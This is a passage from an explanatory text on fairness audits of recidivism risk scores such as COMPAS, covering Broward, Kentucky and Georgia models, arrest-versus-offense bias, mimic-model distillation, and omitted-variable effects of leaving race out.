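Herbinger and colleagues applied GADGET to data on 3,373 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's file on violent recidivism. Their model, a support vector machine (a flexible classifier that is not additive), used age, number of prior offenses, charge degree, race and sex to predict whether COMPAS rated a person high or low risk. The results are therefore about COMPAS ratings, not re-arrests. Herbinger and colleagues add that they can't draw conclusions about the formula inside COMPAS.

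On average, predicted risk was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the population by age and then by number of prior offenses, giving four regions. These splits removed 86 percent of the interaction-related variation among the individual curves. Race and sex made little difference for young defendants with many prior offenses or older defendants with few, but they made more difference for people under 32 with few prior offenses and people over 32 with many.

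The choice of scale could produce some of this pattern. Herbinger and colleagues plot predicted risk as a probability, and a constant race term in log odds changes a probability most when it is near 50 percent. Young defendants with long records tend to have high predictions and older ones with short records low predictions, so the race term changes their predicted risk less. In the other two regions, age and record have opposing effects, and predictions are more likely to fall in the middle. An additive model with a single race term could therefore show larger racial differences in the same two regions. An analyst would have to compare the regions in log odds to tell whether the race effect itself differs.

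### Kentucky, Broward and Georgia

Age patterns also vary by location, which matters for the race term when one racial group is younger than another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) trained explainable boosting machines and other models on 250,778 people in Kentucky and 1,954 records from Broward (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*). They don't report a race term, but they show how much the rest of a recidivism model depends on where the data come from.

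In Broward, the share of people with a new charge within two years is highest between the ages of 18 and 29 and then declines. In Kentucky, recidivism peaks in the early to mid thirties. The Broward rate exceeds 50 percent at some ages, while the Kentucky rate stays below 40 percent. Wang and colleagues also fitted very short scoring rules to both data sets. The Broward rule for general recidivism gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanor charges, and having a charge in the last three years. The Kentucky rule counts only prior arrests, and no short Kentucky rule for any type of crime uses age.

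Some of the contrast may come from how the two datasets define recidivism and age. In Kentucky, a person counted as a recidivist only if a new charge led to a conviction, while in Broward any new charge counted. The Kentucky data also record age at release for people sentenced to prison, so these people appear older than they were when charged. The overall two-year recidivism rates were 20.4 percent in Kentucky and 45.5 percent in Broward.

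| Place tested | AUC of EBM trained there | AUC of EBM trained in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| Broward | 0.663 | 0.612 |
| Kentucky | 0.750 | 0.704 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each place should have its own regularly updated model. The same advice applies to anyone studying a race term. If an analyst applied Kentucky's age curve to Broward, where Black defendants tend to be younger, and then fitted a race term, that term would include some of the extra risk that should be attributed to youth.

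The Kentucky EBM for general recidivism was about equally well calibrated for Black and white people and for men and women. Its AUC was 0.742 for Black people and 0.751 for white people. Predictions of violent recidivism were less reliable, with irregular calibration across both race and sex groups. Calibration was also poor for people in the "other" race category, who made up only about 2.5 percent of the data.

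Using convictions instead of arrests, as Wang and colleagues did in Kentucky, excludes many arrests of people who did nothing wrong. But it still misses offenses that police never discovered, and it makes the data depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts. Counting only convictions would also have cut the Broward file from 1,954 records to 1,297.

*Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, of whom 58 percent had a recorded new crime within three years. One of the models was a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Its features included race and sex, but neither had one of the 11 largest coefficients. The largest was 2.12, for the share of drug tests that were positive for methamphetamine.

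Race's absence from the list is weak evidence that it hardly matters. The smallest coefficient on the list is 0.47, so race could multiply the odds by nearly 1.6 and still not make the list. The model also includes employment and drug tests during parole, which may account for some of the racial difference.

Errors in the Georgia model differed more by sex than by race. Among people with no recorded new crime, the model wrongly predicted a new crime 1.20 times as often for Black people as for white people, but only 0.46 times as often for women as for men. Among people with a recorded new crime, it failed to predict the crime 1.93 times as often for women as for men. Ingram and colleagues suggest that the sex differences may arise because 88 percent of the parolees in the data were men. A lower rate of recorded new crime among women could produce the same pattern.

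### From a racial difference to biased data

Even if nothing is wrong with the features or the fit, a race plot that is not flat could reflect a difference in offending, a difference in how often police record offending, or both. Two invented cases show why a reader can't tell which from the plot. In each, the two groups are alike on every other feature, and everyone who is arrested has reoffended.

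| | People who reoffend | Reoffenders with a recorded outcome | Everyone with a recorded outcome | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal offending** | | | | |
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% | −0.41 |
| Group 0 | 50% | 60% | 30% | −0.85 |
| **Unequal offending** | | | | |
| Group 1 | 40% | 75% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Group 0 | 50% | 60% | 30% | −0.85 |

If both groups reoffend at the same rate, the race term is 0.44 higher for group 1 only because police record a larger share of its reoffenders, and Agarwal and colleagues' suspicion about the data would be right. But the plot would look the same if police recorded 80 percent of reoffenders in both groups and the true reoffending rates were 50 and 37.5 percent. The recorded rates would again be 40 and 30 percent, but the term would reflect a real difference in offending.

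In the case of unequal offending, members of group 1 reoffend less often than members of group 0, but police catch a larger share of those who do. These differences cancel, so the race term is flat and the model gives both groups the same score. That score overstates the risk of group 1 relative to group 0, but an auditor who looked only for a race term would miss the bias in the data.

The ratio of recorded rates always equals the ratio of true rates multiplied by the ratio of recording rates. In the case with unequal offending, that is (40/50) × (75/60) = 1. Arrest data give only the ratio of recorded rates, and many combinations of the other two ratios produce the same value. A larger dataset would give more precise recorded rates, but it wouldn't separate differences in offending from differences in recording. That requires a measure of offending that doesn't depend on arrests.

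Such measures are usually calculated per crime, while recidivism models work per person, and a difference in arrest rates can be smaller per person than per crime. Suppose that each offense leads to an arrest 20 percent of the time in one group and 10 percent in the other, independently of any earlier offense. Among people who commit five offenses in two years, 67 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second are arrested at least once, so the ratio between the groups falls from 2 per offense to about 1.6 per person.

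### Whether arrests track offending

Victims of violent crime can often describe the offender, so researchers can compare offenses that led to an arrest with those that didn't. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied how often violent incidents led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

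| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |

Overall, 56 percent of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42 percent of those with a Black offender. If arrest rates for violent reoffending differed in the same way in a recidivism data set, the race term would understate the difference in offending between Black and white defendants.

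Most of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 percent of simple assault offenders were Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville, where 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but the two areas combined show a gap of 15 points. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. A statewide recidivism model that omits place could therefore attribute differences between police departments to race. This is less likely with data from a single county such as Broward.

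Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each offense, controlling for the people involved, the circumstances, the police agency and the state. The coefficient for a white offender was 0.03 for aggravated assault, 0.04 for simple assault and 0.24 for robbery. It was not statistically significant for rape or murder.

They then tested whether a single coefficient for race was adequate by reweighting the data toward particular kinds of incident and refitting the model. A correctly specified model would have given about the same coefficient each time, but theirs did not. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders when the victim was white, but this difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. The difference was also strong only for middle-aged offenders. The single race coefficient was averaging these different effects,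 much as a single race term in a recidivism model can.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police, often because of past mistreatment, may be less willing to help them. Since most violent crime involves a victim and offender of the same race, either would mean fewer arrests of Black offenders, so racial bias in policing could make the race term smaller.

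Police records omit crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) corrected for this in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* with a national survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether the police found out. They used 11,145 survey incidents with a single offender to estimate how likely the police are to learn of different kinds of crime. They then weighted each police record to account for similar crimes that went unreported. For example, if police learn of 40 percent of a kind of crime, each record counts as 2.5 crimes.

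On average, police learned of about half of violent offenses, and about one in five led to an arrest. Police were slightly more likely to learn of crimes by Black offenders, but those crimes led to arrest less often. After adjusting for unreported crime and the characteristics of each offense, most racial gaps were small. The main exception was robbery, for which white offenders were still more likely to be arrested. The adjustment for unreported crime assumes that survey respondents and police records describe comparable crimes, and that police record every crime they learn of.

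Earlier research on race and arrest is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite some studies that found arrest more likely for Black suspects and several studies of violent crime that found it less likely. Surveys of inmates and of serious juvenile offenders found no racial difference in arrests for violent offenses.

These findings apply less well to most recidivism models, which also predict arrests for nonviolent crimes. In Wang and colleagues' Broward data, 45.5 percent of people had a new charge within two years, but only 21.0 percent had a violent one. For drug and traffic offenses, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Police often find these offenses by looking for them. Drug use and drug sales usually have no victim who could report them in a survey, so the same correction isn't available. The 16 states in the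 2021 study include Kentucky but not Florida, where Broward is.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take the opposite view and call arrest a biased and flawed measure of recidivism. The research they cite includes one estimate that Black people are arrested at more than twice the rate of white people and another of a sevenfold difference. They consider their evidence a strong indication, but not conclusive proof, that biased arrests cause the racial bias they find in the COMPAS data. However, arrest rates per person can't separate offending from policing, because either could raise them.

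The choice of comparison can determine whether a disparity appears. Suppose that a group makes up 20 percent of a city's residents, 50 percent of the people it arrests and 50 percent of the suspects whom victims describe. The group's arrest rate per resident is four times that of everyone else, but its share of arrests matches its share of suspects. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024) makes this argument with arrest data from Cincinnati and warns that a single denominator can mislead. It considers alternatives that account for repeat offenders, gang territories and where police patrol. However, if bias influences where police patrol, adjusting for patrols hides part of that bias.

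*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* compares defendants within COMPAS risk groups and finds a significant racial difference in the timing of re-arrest only in the low-risk group. It finds no significant racial difference in any group in returns to custody without a new offense. Unequal policing could explain why the difference appears only for re-arrest, since it would affect arrests more directly than returns to custody. The paper emphasizes circumstances missing from the data, citing earlier research in which neighborhood disadvantage increased recidivism among people at relatively low individual risk but not among those at higher risk.

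## Auditing a secret risk score by comparing two additive models

Equivant keeps the COMPAS formula secret, so outsiders can't draw its shape plots. But an auditor who has the scores can train an additive model to reproduce them and read that model's plots. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation. Tan, Caruana and colleagues developed this approach over three versions of one paper: *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, *Auditing Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation With Side Information* (2017), and the published version, *Distill-and-Compare* (2018).

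The auditor trains two additive models on the same people, with the same features and algorithm. The mimic model predicts the risk score, and the outcome model predicts the recorded outcome. The mimic model alone might show that the score rates one group as riskier. Comparing it with the outcome model shows whether the difference is larger than the recorded outcomes justify.

### From two models to one difference

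COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, while the outcome model's terms are in log odds. To compare the scales, Tan and colleagues group people by score, compute the log odds of a recorded outcome in each group, and plot them against the score. For COMPAS and a stop-and-frisk score, the plot is close to a straight line, so a one-point increase in score means about the same change in log odds anywhere on the scale. For the Chicago police score, the log odds are nearly flat up to a score of 350 and then rise sharply. Its designers may have stretched the upper part of the scale to separate high-risk people more finely. When the plot is curved like this, Tan and colleagues fit a smooth curve that never decreases, use it to convert the scores to a scale on which the relationship is straight, and train the mimic model on the converted scores.

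After training, they multiply one model's terms by a constant so that both models' predictions have the same standard deviation. A model's predictions vary less than the scores it is trained to match, so without this step the mimic model's terms could look too small.

The first draft instead divided each term by its own standard deviation, which removes any difference in size. Suppose the race term for two equally large groups is +0.4 and −0.4 in the mimic model, and +0.1 and −0.1 in the outcome model. After the division, both terms are +1 and −1, and the fourfold difference is gone. For a feature with only two values, such as sex, the rescaled terms can only match or have opposite signs.

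The last step is to subtract each term of the outcome model from the matching term of the mimic model and to estimate how much of the difference is noise. Tan and colleagues set aside a random 15 percent of the data for testing. They split the rest into 70 percent for training and 15 percent for validation, train both models, and repeat this inner split L times. They then repeat the whole procedure K times with new test sets. Let s_kl(v) and o_kl(v) be the contributions of feature value v in the mimic model and the outcome model, for outer split k and inner split l. The average difference within outer split k is

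d_k(v) = (1/L) Σ_l [s_kl(v) − o_kl(v)],

and d̄(v) is the average of d_k(v) over all K outer splits. The 95 percent confidence interval is

d̄(v) ± 1.96 × √{(1/K) Σ_k [d_k(v) − d̄(v)]²}.

Training both models on the same splits makes the interval for the difference between their terms narrower, because a quirk in the training data often moves both terms in the same direction. Suppose that, relative to group 0, being in group 1 adds 0.20 to the mimic model's prediction and 0.12 to the outcome model's, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.07, and the interval would include zero.

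The intervals are pointwise, so an age plot needs some caution. Across 60 ages, about three differences would look significant by chance even if the two models had the same true age effect, and they would probably be at neighboring ages.

### Why both models include race

COMPAS does not use race, but Tan and colleagues give race and sex to both models. Without these features, any racial difference would spread over the correlated features, where it is harder to see. If the mimic model learns a flat race term, they take this as a sign that the score probably does not use race and is not biased by it.

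The first inference is reasonable when the mimic model reproduces the score well. The second is unreasonable because the race term can be flat even when the groups' average scores differ greatly.

### Tests on scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The stop-and-frisk score adds three points for one circumstance of a stop and one point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these weights from records with 40 features.

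For the Chicago score, Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16 features in the police department's release. The model put almost no weight on the eight that the department says it does not use.

Several of those unused features did help the outcome model predict who would be involved in a shooting. This complicates the comparison, because giving them weight changes the model's terms for the features the score uses. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend training the outcome model twice, once with all available features and once with only those the score uses.

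An auditor of COMPAS cannot follow that advice because the public data lack most of COMPAS's inputs. Both tests were also easier than the COMPAS audit because their data contained every input to the scores.

### What the comparison found for COMPAS

Tan and colleagues used the 6,172-person Broward file with its six features.

| Feature value | Mimic model of COMPAS, compared with the outcome model |
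|---|---|
| Black defendants | Higher risk |
| White defendants | Lower risk |
| Native American defendants | High risk, where the outcome model has relatively low risk |
| Ages 18 and 19 | Low risk, where the outcome model has its highest risk |
| Ages 20 to 70 | About the same |
| Over 70 | Too few people to tell |
| Women | Higher risk |
| Men | Lower risk |
| Prior offenses | About the same, but very uncertain above 30 |

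The result for Native Americans deserves little weight because it is based on 11 people, while the results for Black and white defendants are based on thousands. The comparison relies on recorded outcomes, so it understates how far COMPAS overrates Black defendants' risk if police record a larger share of their reoffending than of white defendants', and overstates it if police record a smaller share.

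The age result shows why a term's shape matters. When Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear and logistic regression, which fit a straight line to age, they found no difference at any age. Their scaling method guaranteed this, because two straight lines that slope the same way become identical when each is divided by its own standard deviation. Even with better scaling, a straight line could not have shown a dip at 18 and 19.

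Because of the same scaling, the result for sex gives only a direction. Being a woman raises risk in the model of COMPAS scores but lowers it in the model of recorded outcomes. Tan and colleagues suspect that COMPAS does not distinguish well between men and women because most of the data are about men. The finding fits ProPublica's figures, in which women rated high risk by COMPAS were rearrested less often than men with the same rating.

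Both models also include a pairwise term for sex and prior offenses, with a similar pattern in each. The term is flat for men, but for women it lowers the risk of those with few prior offenses and raises the risk of those with more than about 10 to 20. Tan and colleagues explain that the main term for prior offenses mostly reflects men, so the pairwise term corrects it for women.

Tan and colleagues treat the two models' agreement on prior offenses, the most important feature, as useful evidence. Close agreement on one feature makes it more likely that the mimic model copies COMPAS faithfully and that the models' disagreements on other features are real.

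The first draft said that COMPAS "is biased for some age and race groups". *Distill-and-Compare* says more cautiously that it "disagrees with ground-truth outcomes" for those groups. The conference's website still has a copy with the earlier title and wording. The later wording is more accurate because the comparison measures a disagreement without explaining it, although arrest records are an imperfect ground truth.

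### The missing questionnaire answers

The mimic model reproduces COMPAS poorly. The table shows the root mean squared error (a measure of typical error) that Tan and colleagues report for each model, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Mimic model | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Additive | 2.01 |
| Additive with pairwise terms | 1.99 |
| Random forest | 2.02 |

The scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a model with an error of 1.99 accounts for only about half of their variance. A random forest, which can combine features freely, did no better than the additive models, so the additive form is probably not what limits their accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest that the public data lack essential features and contain too few people.

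*Distill-and-Compare* includes a test for features missing from the auditor's data. Suppose COMPAS asks about drug use, drug use predicts re-arrest, and the auditor's data do not record it. People who use drugs will tend to have higher scores than the mimic model predicts and more re-arrests than the outcome model predicts, so the two models' errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and near zero for the other data sets.

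A correlation of that size is more meaningful than it looks, because much of the error in predicting a yes-or-no outcome is due to chance. It implies that people whose COMPAS score is two points above the mimic model's prediction are roughly five percentage points more likely to have a recorded outcome than the outcome model predicts. COMPAS therefore appears to contain some predictive information that the six public features lack.

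The test can miss a feature that the score uses but that has no bearing on re-arrest, which would be the most worrying kind of missing input in an audit of bias. Such a feature does not affect the outcome model's errors, so the correlation stays at zero.

How much is missing is easy to misjudge, because many papers describe COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant objects that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. According to the documentation that Rudin and colleagues examined, the general recidivism score uses age, age at first arrest and three subscales:

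| Subscale | Items | Items in the public data |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Vocation and education | 12 | 0 |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 |

The answers to the 22 missing items could easily differ by race, and the mimic model's race term may stand in for them.

This would explain the race difference without showing that COMPAS is fair. Suppose that, among people with similar public data, group 1 is 40 percentage points more likely to report unstable work. COMPAS adds 0.5 in log odds for unstable work, but the weight supported by the recorded outcomes is only 0.3. Neither model includes this answer, so their race terms pick up its effect. The mimic model's race term is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the outcome model's is about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the difference is 0.08. COMPAS uses no racial information here, but it overstates group 1's risk by giving unstable work too much weight.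 If COMPAS gave the answer its proper weight of 0.3, the two race terms would be about equal.

Some of the mimic model's error may come from mistakes in the scores, which it has to fit along with the formula. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records who had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges. According to the documentation, only the two age inputs can lower a score, so Rudin and colleagues suspect that these people's records were entered incorrectly or left out.

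### Reading the age effect from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right kind of model, since the COMPAS documentation describes an additive formula. But they consider the analysis invalid because so many inputs are missing. If age is correlated with the missing answers, for example, the mimic model's age curve will include part of the effect of those answers.

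They tried to isolate the effect of age without distortion from missing inputs. COMPAS computes a raw score, then converts it to the ten-point scale by comparing it with scores in the local population. According to the documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and the subscales. At any age, the lowest possible raw score should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and whose subscale answers add nothing to the score. If the data contain such a person at nearly every age, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows the effect of age, whatever the other inputs are.

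Rudin and colleagues found that the edge is a curve, steepest for young people. It would be a straight line if the documented formula were right.

| General score: ages | Change per year | Violence score: ages | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.033 | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| | | Over 48 | −0.026 |

The general curve is fitted to 100 people and the violence curve to 92, excluding a handful whose recorded ages seemed wrong. Everyone included was first arrested at their current age, so the curves combine the effects of current age and age at first arrest.

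The method assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone with no criminal record who also gave the safest answers about work, education and drugs. Rudin and colleagues could check the criminal records but not the answers. If hardly any 19-year-old has finished school and found steady work, even the lowest score at 19 includes some points for those answers. The lower edge of the scores would then be too high at young ages, and a straight line could look like a curve. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

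The two reconstructions also differ for teenagers. The lower edge is highest at the youngest ages, but Tan and colleagues' mimic model shows low risk at 18 and 19. Missing answers could explain this difference too. The mimic model's age curve includes the average effect of the missing answers at each age, so it would dip if, for instance, teenagers had fewer drug problems. The lower edge includes only the smallest effect found at each age. Tan and colleagues' claim that COMPAS favors very young defendants is therefore less certain than their narrow confidence interval suggests, because the interval measures only random variation.

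Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, both Northpointe employees, responded for the company, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the documented formula an informal description for practitioners and said that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reply that the formula is an equation. They reasonably take the remark about transformations as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, which would support their curve.

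Rudin and colleagues had checked the curve by subtracting it from the scores and modeling the remainder with and without age. Adding age barely improved the predictions, which suggested that the curve had captured the whole effect of age. Jackson and Mendoza also objected to this check, because both models included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues answer that they could find no effect of age at first arrest on its own.

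A third objection, from Jackson and Mendoza, led to a partial correction. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between COMPAS scores and criminal history after removing the effect of age. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues recounted by arrest, the relationship became somewhat clearer, and they now think cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history.

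### Whether COMPAS depends on race beyond age and criminal history

The main target of this reanalysis is ProPublica's regression. ProPublica cited that regression in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* when Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring the groups' different rates of recidivism.

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large race coefficient. They argue that this coefficient proves little because ProPublica grouped ages into broad brackets, and Black defendants were younger at assessment than white defendants (median age 27 versus 33). This objection does not apply to Tan and colleagues, who used a flexible age curve and still found a difference between the two groups. The missing answers are a more serious problem for both studies.

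Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curves from the raw scores and predicted the remainders with and without race as an input. The other inputs were age, age at first arrest and the available items on criminal history. The table gives the root mean squared error.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
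|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues' hypothesis that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly is based on how little adding race reduces the error, but these small improvements are compatible with a sizable race term. In the linear model of the general score, adding race lowers the mean squared error by 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125. If D is the difference between the highest and lowest race coefficients, adding race can lower the mean squared error by at most about D²/4, so D must be at least 2 × √0.0125, or about 0.22. On Rudin and colleagues' age curve, a defendant under 33 would have to be four years younger for the score to rise by that much.

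A feature can matter for group averages and still predict individual scores poorly. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group report unstable work. The 20-percentage-point difference is substantial, but knowing someone's group explains only 4 percent of the variation in the answers. Rudin and colleagues are right that neither their models nor ProPublica's can prove that COMPAS relies on proxies for race, but their results also do not show that the race difference is negligible.

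Rudin and colleagues also question ProPublica's other argument, the unequal error rates, with a rule that uses only age. It predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for no one else. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants, because the Black defendants are younger. The gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large, so age alone does not account for them. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple rule based on age and prior offenses had gaps as large as those of COMPAS.

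They argue that a public rule is easier to debate than a secret one, because everyone can see where its gaps come from and discuss whether using age is fair. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, her commentary on their paper, Chouldechova agrees that transparency is fundamentally important but thinks a simple public formula is not enough. Risk scores inform decisions but don't make them, and an accurate estimate of recidivism risk is only one of the things a judge has to weigh. She adds that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model.

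Rudin and colleagues argue that auditing a risk score would be much easier in many real cases if its formula were public. They doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if it had been a known function of age and criminal history. They also report that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. With a published formula, an auditor could check which inputs COMPAS uses and how it weights them without building a mimic model. Measuring how those inputs affect each racial group would still require the defendants' questionnaire answers.

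## What happens when race is left out and correlated features remain

Several risk scores, including COMPAS, leave out race. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) also left it out of the short scoring rules they built from the records of 33,796 released prisoners. Johndrow and Lum quote the reason given in a press release: "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race."

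A model trained without race, like one with a flat race term, gives the same score to two people who differ only in race, but the groups' average scores can still differ. Johndrow and Lum tested six features in the Broward data: age, sex, adult prior offenses and three counts of juvenile charges. Each was associated with race far more strongly than chance would explain. The models they trained without race still gave the racial groups very different distributions of predicted risk.

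### What counts as a proxy

The usual explanation is that the remaining features act as proxies for race. The word has several meanings, and a feature can be a proxy in one sense but not in another. (Researchers also call a new arrest a proxy for a new offense, but that use concerns the outcome, not the features.)

In the loosest sense, a proxy for race is any feature correlated with race, such as neighborhood in the running example, or prior offenses and age in the Broward data. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, objects that almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated. Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on the population, since its correlation with race could be strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race too, but it would be strange to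 call it a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) examines a stricter definition of a proxy, from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. They count a feature as a proxy only if its correlation with the protected attribute is the sole reason it predicts the outcome. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. If the insurer knew each customer's genes, membership would not improve its predictions of future claims.

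An analyst can apply this test to an additive model by including race and checking whether the feature's term goes flat. In the running example, the neighborhood coefficient is 0.5 with race in the model, so neighborhood is not a proxy in this sense. Prior offenses and age aren't either, because both still affect the predictions in the Broward models that include race. Hellman considers the definition too narrow because it excludes plausible cases of proxy discrimination, such as a lender's use of zip codes. Zip codes also predict repayment through income and wealth, so the definition doesn't count them as proxies.

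Under US constitutional law, the test is intention instead. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs when nearly all veterans were men. The Court held that the law would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard, neighborhood, prior arrests and age are proxies for race only if someone chose them to disadvantage a racial group. Hellman notes that machine learning would then involve almost no proxies. A shape plot could not reveal the few that remained, because it contains no information about why features were chosen.

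Hellman also describes accounts in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with race. Neighborhood would often qualify because of segregation, and prior arrests would qualify where police watched one group more closely, but age probably would not. Hellman argues that we can't tell which account is right from how people ordinarily use the word "proxy", and that the important question is whether decisions based on the feature should face the same legal and moral scrutiny as decisions based on race. An additive model can't be used to decide that question, but it can show how much of the race effect a feature picks up when race is left out.

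### Where the race effect goes

Suppose the outcome is

y = a + bX + cR + e,

where X is a feature, R is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, and e is an error unrelated to both. An analyst who leaves out race and fits a straight line by least squares gets the slope Cov(X,y)/Var(X). Substituting the formula for y gives

slope = [b·Var(X) + c·Cov(X,R)] / Var(X) = b + c·Cov(X,R)/Var(X).

The second part, called omitted-variable bias, is the race coefficient multiplied by the slope of a line that predicts race from the feature.

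In the running example, b is 0.5 and c is 0.4. Half of all people live in the neighborhood, so Var(X) is 0.25. Forty percent of all people both live there and belong to group 1, so Cov(X,R) is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Without race, the neighborhood coefficient becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15/0.25 = 0.74, and the intercept rises from 0 to 0.08, which keeps the average score the same.

| | Share of all people | Score with race in the model | Score without race | Change |
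|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, outside the neighborhood | 40% | 0 | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| Group 0, in the neighborhood | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Group 1, outside the neighborhood | 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| Group 1, in the neighborhood | 40% | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

The group gap falls from 0.70 to 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.444. Predictions rise most for members of group 0 who live in the neighborhood. The model now adds an effect of race to their predictions because most of their neighbors belong to group 1. Predictions fall by the same amount for members of group 1 who live elsewhere.

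With race in the model, neighborhood contributes 0.30 to the gap and race contributes 0.40, for a total of 0.70. Leaving race out multiplies the 0.40 by 0.36, the squared correlation between neighborhood and race, so the gap falls to 0.30 + 0.144 = 0.444. With several features, the multiplier is the share of the variance in race that a linear combination of those features can explain. If that combination determines race exactly, leaving race out does not change the gap.

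Leaving race out can reverse the gap in average scores between groups. In the earlier example, the race coefficient is 0.4, the neighborhood coefficient is −0.5, and group 1 scores 0.10 higher on average. Without race, the neighborhood coefficient becomes −0.26 and group 1 scores 0.156 lower on average, although its average recorded outcome is still 0.10 higher.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is only approximate. A model without race averages the two groups' probabilities, and the log odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log odds. The discrepancy is small when the race effect is small and grows with it. If the scores in the running example are log odds, the neighborhood coefficient becomes 0.736 instead of 0.74. For a larger effect, suppose two groups are the same size and equally likely to live in the neighborhood. The log odds start at −1, increase by 1 for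 living in the neighborhood, and increase by 2 for belonging to group 1. Leaving out race then lowers the neighborhood coefficient from 1 to about 0.80, even though neighborhood and race are uncorrelated.

The result extends to curved terms. If a least-squares model has one feature besides race and can fit any curve, leaving out race changes that feature's term from f(x) to

f(x) + c·p(x) + a constant,

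where p(x) is the share of people with feature value x who belong to group 1. Suppose that group 1 makes up 60 percent of 20-year-olds and 40 percent of 50-year-olds, and c is again 0.4. The age curve then shows an extra difference of 0.08 between those ages, which a reader would take for an effect of youth. With several features, the additions to the separate terms together come as close as they can to c times each person's probability of belonging to group 1. Pairwise terms can bring them closer.

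### The case against leaving race out of training

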